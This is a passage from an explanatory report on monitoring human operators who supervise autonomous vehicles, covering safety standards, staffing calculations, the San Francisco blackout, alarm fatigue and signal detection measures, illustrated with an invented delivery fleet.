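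Ratiu and colleagues suggest checking the indicators themselves. If a serious incident happens before any indicator lower down in the safety case has crossed its threshold, the set of indicators was not good enough to give warning. In the invented fleet, if a vehicle hits a cyclist in a month when all four claims passed, the crash should prompt a search for a missing claim as well as for its cause.

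UL 4600 separates lagging indicators, which count past harm, from leading indicators, which can warn of harm before it happens. Lagging indicators alone do not satisfy the standard. Late pickups are a leading indicator because most of them hurt nobody. UL 4600 also requires companies to link the data to the system version that produced it and to consider whether a software update calls for new indicators. The invented company should therefore not combine pickup times from before and after an update that changed which questions the vehicles send.

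### What UL 4600 leaves out

The current third edition of UL 4600 (UL, 2023) assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision. Its scope excludes whether a remote driver can control a vehicle safely and whether a person is alert enough to take over, so following the standard does not show that a company's operators are good enough.

Two examples in the standard's scope show what it does and doesn't cover. In one, a vehicle that should never hand control to its occupant does so with three seconds' warning. The standard covers that fault, but not whether three seconds is long enough. In the other, the vehicle is designed to give a qualified driver ten seconds' warning. The standard covers a failure to give the full ten seconds, but not whether ten seconds is enough.

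UL 4600 requires the company to identify what the safety case expects of people who do something other than drive, such as answering a vehicle's prompts. The standard does not cover how to make sure they do it. In the invented fleet, it covers Claim D, because the vehicle has to stop by itself. It also requires the company to state that it relies on operators to answer prompts, but gives no method for showing that they meet Claims A and B. The human performance in Claim C is out of scope altogether, although the standard covers whether the vehicle responds properly to remote commands.

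These limits are reasonable for a standard about vehicles that need no supervision, and UL states them openly. But a buyer or regulator can learn very little about a fleet's control room from its conformance to UL 4600.

One principle from the standard is still useful for claims about people. If a company excludes a difficult condition from those in which its vehicles operate, it must show that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk. In UL's example, the safety case for a vehicle that is not meant to operate in snow must still deal with snow that nobody forecast. Likewise, if the invented company excludes citywide power cuts from Claim A, it must still explain what its vehicles and operators will do during one.

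### How nuclear plants keep their conclusions up to date

Nuclear regulators have dealt with human operators for longer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) to review how applicants design plants around the people who run them. Before a plant opens, the applicant tests the complete control room, with its crews and procedures, in a range of simulated conditions. The last of the model's twelve elements, human performance monitoring, covers whether the conclusions from that test hold for the life of the plant.

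The NRC asks for enough evidence to be reasonably confident that staff have kept the skills they need, but it does not expect plants to repeat the full test periodically. The monitoring programme starts when the plant first loads fuel. It has to track performance over time and, after a change to the plant, show that people perform as the analysis behind the change assumed. For example, if engineers justified a new display by assuming that operators would find a fault within five minutes, the plant should check that they do.

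How closely a plant monitors each human action depends on how much that action matters to safety, and the programme should detect a decline in performance before it compromises the plant. The NRC suggests monitoring operators during the simulator sessions they already attend for training. For emergencies that cannot be observed or simulated properly, the plant should use the available information that comes closest to real conditions.

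When performance declines, the company has to find out why, and whether the cause is isolated or could affect other people and tasks. If one operator in the hypothetical control room is slow because of a faulty headset, the company can replace the headset. If a new screen layout slows everyone down, the results of every operator's tests on the old layout may no longer be valid.

NUREG-0711 is guidance for the NRC's reviewers. It is not legally binding and gives no thresholds that a delivery company could copy. A nuclear plant also has licensed operators, a simulator of its own control room and a design that changes slowly, while a delivery fleet may change its software several times a year. The principle still applies, but a fleet probably has to check its assumptions much more often.

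### Finding the claims and the causes behind them

A company can only monitor the assumptions it knows it has made. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues compared four ways of looking for risks in how people and automated machines interact. They held three one-day workshops, each with eight or nine people from the mining industry, on driverless haul trucks, automated underground coal cutting and remotely operated processing plants.

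Participants found a conventional list of hazards easy to use and the most helpful for spotting threats. The method with the highest overall effectiveness used questions about how people might plausibly behave, including whether they might put a task off, guess, copy what had worked before or follow the procedure exactly. No single method was enough for all three cases. The scenarios were hypothetical and much of the comparison rested on participants' opinions, so it cannot establish which method would prevent the most accidents. But the questions about behaviour take little effort to ask, and "What if an operator guesses?" leads directly to Claim B.

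TRL, a British transport research company, worked backward from dangerous events to their causes for a project testing remotely supervised vehicles. *In-use safety monitoring requirements for remote operation* (Forrest, Head and colleagues, 2022) sorts these events and causes into three levels. Level 1 is the dangerous event, such as a vehicle stranded in a traffic lane. Level 2 is the general reason, such as an inattentive operator, a badly managed handover or a breakdown in communication. Level 3 is the specific fault, such as a weak connection that caused the communication breakdown.

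For the stranded vehicle, they propose measuring the time between its request and the operator's action, much as in Claim A. They don't set an acceptable limit because it will vary between types of operation. For example, a vehicle stuck on a busy road is far more dangerous than one stuck in a warehouse.

Suppose pickups in the invented control room get slower. The company can see from the level 1 figure that vehicles are waiting longer, but it could hire more operators when the real cause is a video link that takes 30 seconds to load. It needs measurements at levels 2 and 3 to find the cause. These can also give early warning, since a poor connection or a distracted operator often causes no harm the first time.

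Some causes will not appear in any log. Forrest and colleagues give the example of an operator who lets a vehicle run a red light because they trusted it to stop. The records may show that the operator did nothing, but the company would have to investigate further to find out why.

These methods can produce a good list of claims, but it may be out of date a year later. In *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) propose an assessment that a company can repeat throughout a system's life. Assessors use the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram to examine how design features help people anticipate events and stay in control in various scenarios. The assessment produces claims about the human interaction and records the context in which each holds.

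The company repeats the assessment at planned points to update the evidence, and whenever events in operation suggest that a claim needs revising. In the invented fleet, the assessors might ask whether an operator who answers "No" to a question about a school bus realises that the vehicle will then drive on. If the screen used to say so and a redesign removed the message, an earlier claim about operators' answers may no longer hold, even before anyone has made a mistake. The diagrams help the company find such claims, but it still has to measure how operators perform.

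### What changes if the vehicle can stop by itself

Claim D makes a great difference to how much safety depends on the other three. Suppose the invented vehicles had no fallback and every late pickup led to danger. Claim A allows 5% of pickups to be late, so one request in 20 could be dangerous. Now suppose the vehicles stop by themselves when nobody answers, and that this fails once in 10,000 times. The rate becomes

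0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005,

or one request in 200,000. The company might then reasonably treat Claim A as mainly about delays and blocked roads. But the failure rate has to come from situations in which nobody answered. If a network fault both cuts off the operators and deprives the vehicle of information it needs to stop safely, tests with a working network will give too low a figure.

Claim D helps less with Claim C. If the vehicle is stationary when the operator takes the call, a slow handover only lengthens the wait. Once the operator is driving, however, the fallback may stop the vehicle if the connection drops, but it may not prevent the operator from steering the vehicle into a cyclist.

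The fallback does not help with Claim B, because it applies only when nobody answers, and in the Austin school bus case the assistant answered wrongly. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that by November 2026 federal regulators were investigating whether Waymo's software fix had worked, after reports of its cars passing stopped school buses continued. Better bus recognition will not prevent an error like the Austin assistant's unless the car can also reject the answer it gets. With Claim D in place, Claim B therefore probably deserves the most attention of the three.

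A vehicle that has stopped safely can still get in the way of the emergency services, as in the San Francisco power cut. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin at the start of March 2026, and a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way. The Austin Chronicle reports that firefighters in the city also found four or five Waymo cars stacked up at a junction, with ambulances queuing behind them. Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to direct the cars with hand signals. This failed, and the cars moved after the responders contacted remote assistance.

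None of the invented company's four claims covers this situation properly. Claims A and B start when the vehicle sends a message, and Claim C starts when an operator takes a call. A vehicle that has stopped as designed may not detect that it is blocking anyone. The first call may come from a firefighter, and the log of vehicle requests will not record how long the firefighter waited. The company needs another claim for calls from the emergency services, with a time limit for clearing the road. It also has to include location in its definition of a safe stop, because a vehicle that stops gently outside a fire station may still delay a fire engine.

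## Measuring workload and deciding how many machines one person can supervise

Claim A in the invented fleet's safety case, that operators open 95% of requests within 60 seconds, can hold only if operators have time to open them. A company therefore needs to know how much of its operators' time the work takes up and how demanding they find it. These can differ, because an operator watching a van drive slowly past a school gate may be working hard while handling no requests.

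### Four ways to measure workload

| Measure | Cost | How it can mislead | Use on every shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | A few minutes of each operator's time | People forget the worst moments, or give the answer they think is safe | Yes, if it is short |
| Performance on a second task | Software, and some of the operator's attention | Some people neglect the second task, others the main one | No, it belongs in a simulator |
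| Eye and body signals | Sensors, calibration and analysis | Pupils react to bright screens, and heart rates to coffee | Possible, but hard to justify |
| Utilisation from logs | Little, once the logs exist | Logs miss watching, thinking and phone calls | Yes |

The best-known questionnaire is NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index. People rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did, and researchers combine the ratings into one score. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser et al., 2025) used it with 23 people who remotely guided simulated cars through roadworks. Each person had 120 seconds to handle one to four simultaneous requests. The average score rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four, on a 20-point scale. People also missed more requests and left cars waiting longer.

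How people gave instructions mattered almost as much as the number of requests. The average workload score was 6.1 when they chose from paths the car suggested and 9.7 when they drew the path with a mouse. A company might therefore reduce workload about as much by redesigning a screen as by hiring staff. The participants were all under 30 and had no experience of remote operation, so their scores are a poor guide to how trained operators would cope.

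Ratings like these can be hard to interpret. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 students and researchers monitored one simulated vehicle at a time, either a car or a drone. About ten seconds into each trial, up to three other vehicles closed in on it. Participants then reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order. They relied on screens, a vest that vibrated to indicate each hazard's position, or both.

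Average workload ratings were about 4.7 for the car and 5.6 for the drone. However, hazards could approach the drone from 14 positions at three heights, and the car from only eight positions on one level. The extra positions may explain the difference, so the experiment does not establish that drones in general are harder to supervise. Because each person watched one vehicle at a time, a company also cannot use the experiment to decide how many vehicles to assign to each operator.

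The vest made no significant difference to workload, but people rated their awareness of the situation higher with it. In the drone trials, they rated it higher with the vest on and the screens off than with the screens alone. The vest may well have improved their awareness, since it signalled where each hazard was. But the researchers analysed how aware people felt, not how accurate their reports were, so some of the increase could reflect confidence. Wang and colleagues also point out that ratings given after a trial cannot capture moment-to-moment changes. The problem is worse in a control room, where an operator overwhelmed for ten minutes may truthfully describe an eight-hour shift as fairly quiet.

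A second task can help detect changes in workload. A researcher might ask an operator to press a button whenever a tone sounds, and treat slow or missed presses as a sign that the main job is using up the operator's attention. On a live shift, though, the tones would take attention away from real vehicles.

Sensors can collect data without interrupting the person being monitored, and eye trackers are useful for designing screens. For example, Colley and colleagues found that their participants hardly looked at the list of waiting requests. But a raised heart rate could result from a heavy workload, an argument with a manager or a run up the stairs.

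Sensors also raise the hardest privacy questions. European Union law gives health data special protection, and an employee's consent may not be valid because refusing an employer is difficult. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Rules differ elsewhere, so a company should get local legal advice before monitoring operators' heart rates. Logs and questionnaires are personal data too if they identify the operator. Reporting workload by team and hour, and keeping it out of disciplinary decisions, protects staff and probably makes their answers more honest.

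The remaining option for routine use is utilisation, the share of an operator's time spent handling requests, along with an occasional short questionnaire to catch work that the logs don't record. A company calculates utilisation by multiplying the number of requests by the average handling time and dividing by the total time its operators were on duty. The result can be too low if some work isn't logged, such as an hour on the phone to the fire service. It can also be too high, because operators with little to do may take longer over each request.

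### How many operators Claim A needs

Suppose the example fleet of 120 vehicles sends one request a minute in total, and each request takes an operator three minutes on average. The load is then 1 × 3 = 3 operators, enough work to keep three people busy without a pause.

A common shortcut for the number of vehicles one person can handle, called fan-out, gives the same answer. Each vehicle sends a request every 120 minutes, so it needs help for three minutes and runs alone for 117. Fan-out is then

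1 + 117/3 = 40 vehicles per operator,

or three operators for the fleet. In practice, three would not be enough. Requests come at irregular intervals, and operators with no spare time can never catch up after a busy spell. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that predictions of this kind must include the time vehicles spend waiting because of their interaction with the operator, since long waits could lead to a system failure.

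Call centres use a formula called Erlang C to estimate such waits. With N operators and a load of a, the probability that a request has to wait at all is

P(wait) = X / (S + X),

where X = (aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − a), and S is the sum of aᵏ/k! for k from 0 to N − 1. For five operators and a load of 3, X is 5.06 and S is 16.38, so P(wait) is 0.236. The probability of waiting longer than a time t, when the average handling time is h, is

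P(wait longer than t) = P(wait) × e^(−(N − a)t/h).

For a limit of one minute, this gives 0.236 × e^(−2/3) = 0.12. With five operators, about 12% of requests therefore wait more than 60 seconds, which exceeds the 5% maximum in Claim A.

| Operators on duty (invented fleet) | Utilisation | Average wait | Requests waiting over 60 seconds | Claim A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 92 seconds | 37% | Fails |
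| 5 | 60% | 21 seconds | 12% | Fails |
| 6 | 50% | 6 seconds | 4% | Holds |
| 7 | 43% | 2 seconds | 1% | Holds |

Going from five operators to six cuts late pickups by more than two-thirds, even though five operators already have 40% of their time free. A manager who looked only at the average wait would probably be satisfied with five.

The formula assumes that any operator can take any request, that operators take requests in order of arrival, and that all six stay at their desks. To keep six at work through breaks and sick days, a company needs more than six on the rota. The formula also assumes a steady average rate of requests and a particular spread of handling times, with many short and a few long. Small changes in these inputs can change the result a lot. If the average handling time rises from three minutes to four, six operators leave 17% of requests waiting too long. A software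 update could have this effect if it let the vehicles resolve the easy cases without an operator and the number of hard cases grew with the fleet.

Most importantly, the formula assumes that requests arrive independently, meaning that one vehicle's request doesn't make another's more likely. This is reasonable for parked lorries and blocked driveways on different streets, but it fails when many vehicles meet the same problem. Suppose 12 vehicles request help at the same moment and each needs exactly three minutes. Six operators take six of the requests, and the other six wait three minutes. If no other requests arrive that hour, half of the requests are answered late even though utilisation is only 10%.

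A longer surge is much worse. Suppose a power cut quadruples requests to four a minute. Six operators who take three minutes per request can clear only two a minute, so the queue grows by two a minute. After 30 minutes, 60 requests are waiting, which is half the fleet, and a vehicle joining the queue can expect to wait half an hour. If requests then return to normal, the queue shrinks by only one a minute and takes an hour to empty.

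The real queue might be shorter, because a waiting vehicle does not send another request, or longer, because a stopped vehicle can block others, which then request help too. Either way, the company would need more than 12 operators to keep up. It is unlikely to pay for twice its usual staff just in case of a power cut, so it also needs ways to reduce the number of requests, such as withdrawing vehicles early or letting them handle dark signals alone.

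### Whether 70% is a safe limit

According to a popular rule, people perform worse when they are busy more than about 70% of the time. Writers usually trace it to research on air traffic controllers and on people directing simulated missiles. Those jobs differ from answering queries sent by a van, and neither the Coventry experiment described below nor the one by Colley and colleagues tested the limit. Exceeding 70% is therefore a reasonable cue to look more closely at a team's work, but the rule is weak evidence of a sharp boundary between safe and dangerous workloads at that level.

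The supposed 70% limit on utilisation is also a poor guide to waiting times, which depend heavily on team size. If requests take three minutes, a single operator at 70% utilisation leaves 63% of them waiting for more than a minute. Twenty operators who share a queue at 70% leave about 1%, because one of them is nearly always about to become free. The invented team of five breaches Claim A at 60%, well under the supposed limit. A company should first choose staffing that meets the time budget, then check separately whether people at that level of utilisation make more mistakes or report exhaustion.

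### Why too little work is also a hazard

Coventry University researchers tested how many vehicles one person can monitor, a different job from answering requests. Previous estimates ranged from two vehicles to 12, largely because most studies had mixed monitoring with intervening, according to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025). In the experiment, 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated vehicles in a suburban setting modelled on Coventry. They only had to spot vehicles that might need help and pass them to a separate remote operator.

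Participants were most aware of the situation with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage, often misjudging which situations needed a person and handing over control unnecessarily. An unnecessary handover can stop a vehicle that was driving well and occupy a colleague whom another vehicle needs.

The evidence about nine vehicles is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, people coped with temporary surges of up to nine without a significant drop in performance. However, Coventry University's news release *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance dropped considerably at nine. Both could be true, because a sizeable drop among 24 people may not reach statistical significance, but a company should not plan for nine on this evidence.

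The news release also says one person can "safely" monitor five, but a simulator experiment can't establish that. The participants were experienced drivers with little experience of monitoring, and they took an average of 13 seconds to respond. A van travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 108 metres in that time. Whether the delay is safe depends on what the van does in the meantime.

Remote assistants face a different kind of underload, because a strict limit on how long requests can wait may leave them with almost nothing to do. Suppose the invented fleet sends one request every ten minutes at night. A single operator would leave 24% of requests waiting for more than a minute, so Claim A fails. Two operators would leave only 2%, but each would be idle for 85% of the shift, with fewer chances to practise and more time for their attention to drift.

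The company could combine its night desk with another city's, so that each operator gets more requests and each vehicle still has several operators to call on. It could also give operators other work that they can drop at once, preferably something that involves looking at vehicles, such as reviewing recordings. Cutting the night shift to one person would also increase utilisation, but vehicles would have to wait whenever that person was busy.

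No single ratio of vehicles to people suits all of these jobs. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots? (2023)* describes a field exercise in which one person at a time directed a large swarm of real and virtual vehicles and achieved the mission's goals. But the evaluation included only two people, and directing a swarm's mission is very different from judging whether each of 100 vans may pass a school bus. MITRE's *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (2025) treats staffing ratios as one of seven elements of operations centre design, which also include remote assistance and incident response.

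### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Some traffic signals were dark by noon. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests to confirm dark signals rose far above usual, and assistants took longer to answer. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up efforts to park its cars or return them to their depots.

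*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA, 2026)* reports that the first firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and had to move it so that other crews could get through. At 5:14 p.m., dispatchers sent out an ambulance, but a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. City staff called the company's emergency services hotline at 5:28 and 5:55 to find out when help would come, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew heading to a building fire. The dispatcher who called about it was still on hold at 5:53, 21 minutes after the city had first told companies to keep their vehicles away.

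Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to the hotline. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road. There had been a warning about staffing for emergencies six months before the blackout, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response.

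Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Some cars stopped more than once, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA both describe the total as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, and that it cannot be certain every stop needed help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars. It knew of two that emergency workers had moved, while the city counted at least four such incidents.

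These figures count each stop once, whether it lasted two minutes or an hour, so they do not measure how long the cars blocked the road. The city's records give some idea of the effect. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. City staff were too busy to record everything, so the true number is probably higher. As in the invented power cut, the problem continued after the decision meant to end it. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

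Waymo attributes the delays to the surge in requests. Before Waymo published that explanation, Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggested several possible causes, including lost wireless connections, cars that rejected the advice they received, and a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Poor sorting could make delays grow beyond what a shortage of assistants would cause. Given Waymo's explanation, a backlog is the most likely main cause, but poor sorting may also have made it worse.

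Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In the blackout, almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of service, so an earlier alert could have helped. Staff can now also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company described a system for prioritising problems, more training for hotline staff and better staffing during major incidents, but it did not give the number of extra staff.

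California has also changed its rules to require companies to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and to let local officials electronically order vehicles to leave an area, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Answering quickly is only the first step, because the person who answers must still get the car moved.

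Fixing the response to dark signals does not prevent other kinds of mass stoppage. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic that July ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours, and more assistants could not have recharged them. Waymo reduced its fleet before heavy rain flooded streets on 18 November 2026, and paused the service at around 11 a.m. that day, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down, but there were fewer cars on the road to get stuck.

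### What 70 assistants for 3,000 cars means

Waymo's figure of about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars played a large part in the argument over the blackout. Whether 70 is enough depends on how many cars are in service, how often they send requests and how long each request takes, and companies have been unwilling to disclose their request rates.

Suppose all 3,000 cars are on the road, each sends one request an hour, and an assistant needs 30 seconds to answer. The requests would occupy 25 assistants full time, so 70 assistants would be busy 36% of the time. If each car instead sent two requests an hour and each took a minute, the work would require 100 assistants, and 70 could not keep up. Both sets of figures are invented, but the published ratio of cars to assistants is consistent with either. The 70 also include the team that coordinates with emergency services and deals with the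 aftermath of collisions, so some may not be free to answer routine requests.

The ratio does not explain the delays during the blackout either. If 70 assistants had each answered a request every 30 seconds, they could have dealt with one from each of the 829 cars in about six minutes, but the delays lasted far longer. Requests may have taken more than 30 seconds to answer, the cars may have sent several each, or too few assistants may have been available to San Francisco. Hiring would help most with a shortage of assistants, while better software might help more with repeated requests.

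## Measuring how operators respond to alerts

With enough staff, operators will open every request in time, but an operator can open a request without understanding it. In the invented fleet, that would count as a success under Claim A. The company therefore also has to measure what operators do once an alert appears. An alert is any signal meant to draw an operator's attention to something that may need action, such as a vehicle's request for help, a coloured border on a screen or a buzzer in a power station.

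### What a log can record

Suppose a van in the invented fleet stops behind a coach and prompts the operator to say whether the coach is a school bus loading children. The operator has to notice the prompt, click to acknowledge it, understand what the video shows, decide on an answer and send it.

| Stage | What a log can record | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | When the alert appeared | When the operator first saw it, unless there is an eye tracker |
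| Acknowledging | When the operator opened or silenced it | Whether they read it |
| Understanding | Which camera views they opened, and for how long | What they made of them |
| Deciding | The answer they chose | Their reason, unless the screen asks for one |
| Acting | The command they sent and what the vehicle did | Phone calls and conversations in the room |

Acknowledgement is the easiest stage to time, so companies are likely to rely on it. But an operator who clicks by habit acknowledges an alert faster than one who reads the prompt first.

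Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Clinicians closed 67% of the alerts about hospital inpatients in under three seconds. The typical clinician saw only 12 alerts a month, although the busiest 5% saw about 41% of all alerts. Elias and colleagues suspect that clinicians closed many alerts without reading them.

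However, someone who has seen the same message 50 times can recognise it at a glance. When the hospitals introduced an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure, clinicians typically spent ten seconds on it for the first two months and six seconds from the third month on. The drop could mean that they learned to read it faster or that they stopped reading it properly. Alerts about patient safety stayed open longer than the rest, but they were also rarer and more likely to require typing. The researchers could not determine whether longer viewing led to better care.

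The company can still use response times to identify some answers that nobody could have thought through. If the video in the invented control room takes four seconds to load, an operator who answers after two seconds cannot have used it. The company can count such answers automatically. It can learn much less from a slower answer, because the operator may have spent the time studying the scene or talking to a colleague.

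### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

Suppose one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of the dangers but also raises an alert in 5% of safe situations. In 100,000 situations there are 100 dangers, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises 4,995 false alerts in the 99,900 safe situations. The share of alerts that are real is

99 / (99 + 4,995) = 0.019,

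or about 2%. An operator therefore receives about 50 false alerts for every real one, from a detector that sounds excellent on paper.

Catching the last 1% of dangers would hardly change this share, because nearly all the alerts come from safe situations. To make half the alerts real, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%. It could make the detector less sensitive, but the detector would then miss more dangers. Better sensors or a second, different check might reduce false alarms without missing more dangers.

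Hospitals have dealt with alarm fatigue for years. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, cites estimates that 85% to 99% of alarms in intensive care are false or clinically insignificant. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A short delay before each alarm sounded would presumably have prevented many of these. However, some brief alarms may be real, and the delay would also hold back longer alarms that need a response.

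### How people respond when most alarms are false

In laboratory experiments, people generally respond to a smaller share of alarms when fewer of them are real. Many people's response rate roughly matches the share of alarms that have been real, so they answer about half if about half have been real. An operator who did this with the detector above would respond to one alert in 50 and miss nearly every danger.

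Evidence from working hospitals is harder to interpret. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical, typically caused by a loose or faulty sensor. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most serious alarms about patients and 132 seconds for less serious ones.

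Staff took longer to confirm alarms in hours with more alarms. The researchers estimated that with an extra 50 alarms an hour, staff took less than half a second longer to confirm serious alarms and about ten seconds longer to confirm the others. Staff seem to have kept confirming serious alarms quickly by letting the others wait. However, hours with many alarms probably also had more patients and other work, so the alarms may not have caused the delay. The researchers could not tell true alarms from false ones, so they could not check whether the alarms staff ignored were false.

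Their interviews suggest another cause of slow responses. Nobody was specifically responsible for the central monitor screens, and one doctor described colleagues hearing an alarm and assuming it was someone else's problem. A control room with a shared queue could have the same difficulty, which it can reduce by assigning each alert to a named operator.

Making alarms easier to check may help too. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* tested a smartwatch that helped nurses check alarms. The median response time fell from 8.1 minutes to 3.3 for alarms that needed action and from 3.6 minutes to 1.6 for those that didn't. Both fell by more than half, so the watch probably made checking quicker in general rather than specifically helping nurses pick out the alarms that needed action.

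Process plants use guidance on alarm rates to keep the load manageable. The usual benchmark, found in the US standard ISA-18.2, is an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, and an operator can manage roughly two at most. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. Nurses in the two larger Swedish departments averaged 17 or 18 alarms an hour each, about three times the benchmark.

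*CRIOP* (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for checking whether a control centre can cope with both normal running and emergencies. It reports that serious deficiencies in alarm handling remain in control rooms and drillers' cabins despite existing guidance.

A fleet should not rely on the benchmark alone, because it measures the number of alarms but not how long each one takes to handle. In the hypothetical fleet, six operators share 60 requests an hour, or ten each, which is above the benchmark but below the maximum. During that fleet's power cut, each operator would receive about seven requests in ten minutes. The queue would keep growing even though this rate is not a flood by the industry's definition.

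### Telling inability from reluctance

An operator who acts on fewer real alerts than before may have become worse at recognising them, or may recognise them as well as ever but want more evidence before acting. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations.

The theory assumes that each alert gives the operator an impression of danger. Real alerts look more dangerous on average, but some false ones look worse than some real ones. The operator acts when the impression passes a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart real and false alerts appear to the operator, and the criterion, c, measures how high the cut-off is:

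d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of real alerts the operator acts on, and F is the share of false alerts they act on. The function z, which most spreadsheets can calculate, converts a share into a position on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. A criterion of zero means the operator is as likely to miss a real alert as to act on a false one, and a positive criterion means they are more reluctant to act.

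Suppose that in January an operator in the invented fleet acts on 90% of real alerts and 10% of false ones. By June, these rates might have changed in one of two ways.

| Invented operator | Acts on real alerts | Acts on false alerts | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| June, more reluctant | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| June, less able to tell | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

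In both versions of June, the operator misses 30% of real alerts. The reluctant operator can still tell real alerts from false ones as well as in January, so more training in recognising hazards would probably achieve little. The company should instead cut the number of false alerts, explain what missing a real one could lead to, and check whether supervisors have been criticising people for stopping vehicles unnecessarily. The operator who can no longer tell real alerts from false ones may need clearer video, a better-worded question, more practice or some rest.

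An operator's growing reluctance to act on alerts can look like progress. Suppose one receives 1,000 alerts in both January and June, 20 of them real each month. In January, they act on 98 false alerts and miss two real ones. In June, having grown more reluctant, they act on about 20 false alerts and miss six real ones. A manager who tracks only unnecessary interventions would see them fall by about 80% and would not see that missed dangers had tripled.

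Reluctance is not always wrong, though. If an unnecessary stop has a real cost, such as a blocked junction, an operator should require more evidence when most alerts are false. According to the theory, the best cut-off satisfies

e^(c × d′) = (false alerts / real alerts) × (cost of an unnecessary action / cost of a missed danger).

With 49 false alerts for each real one, the January cut-off is best if a missed danger is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary action. The reluctant operator's June cut-off is best if a missed danger is only about seven times as bad. For a school bus, a missed danger could kill a child and an unnecessary action means a short wait, so seven looks far too low.

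These calculations assume that operators' impressions of real alerts vary as much as their impressions of false ones, which may not be true. Real alerts are so rare that a hit rate of 70% may be based on only ten of them, seven of which the operator caught. Planted tests can supply more cases. If an operator catches every real alert in a small sample, the z-score of the hit rate is infinite, so analysts usually adjust the counts slightly before calculating it.

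### A visual alert that reduced interventions

An alert can also shift the cut-off in a way its designers did not expect. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) reports a further result from the Coventry experiment on monitoring several vehicles at once. The coloured border around each vehicle's video normally turned amber when the vehicle had stood still for ten seconds. In each trial, the researchers omitted the amber alert from the last event for one vehicle, although the vehicle stood still for much longer than ten seconds.

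People intervened more often without the alert, although the researchers had expected them to miss more vehicles in need of help. This happened both in situations designed to prompt an intervention and in situations that needed none. The alert therefore reduced unnecessary interventions, but also some that the researchers may have wanted. Since both fell, it probably made people more reluctant to intervene rather than helping them tell the situations apart.

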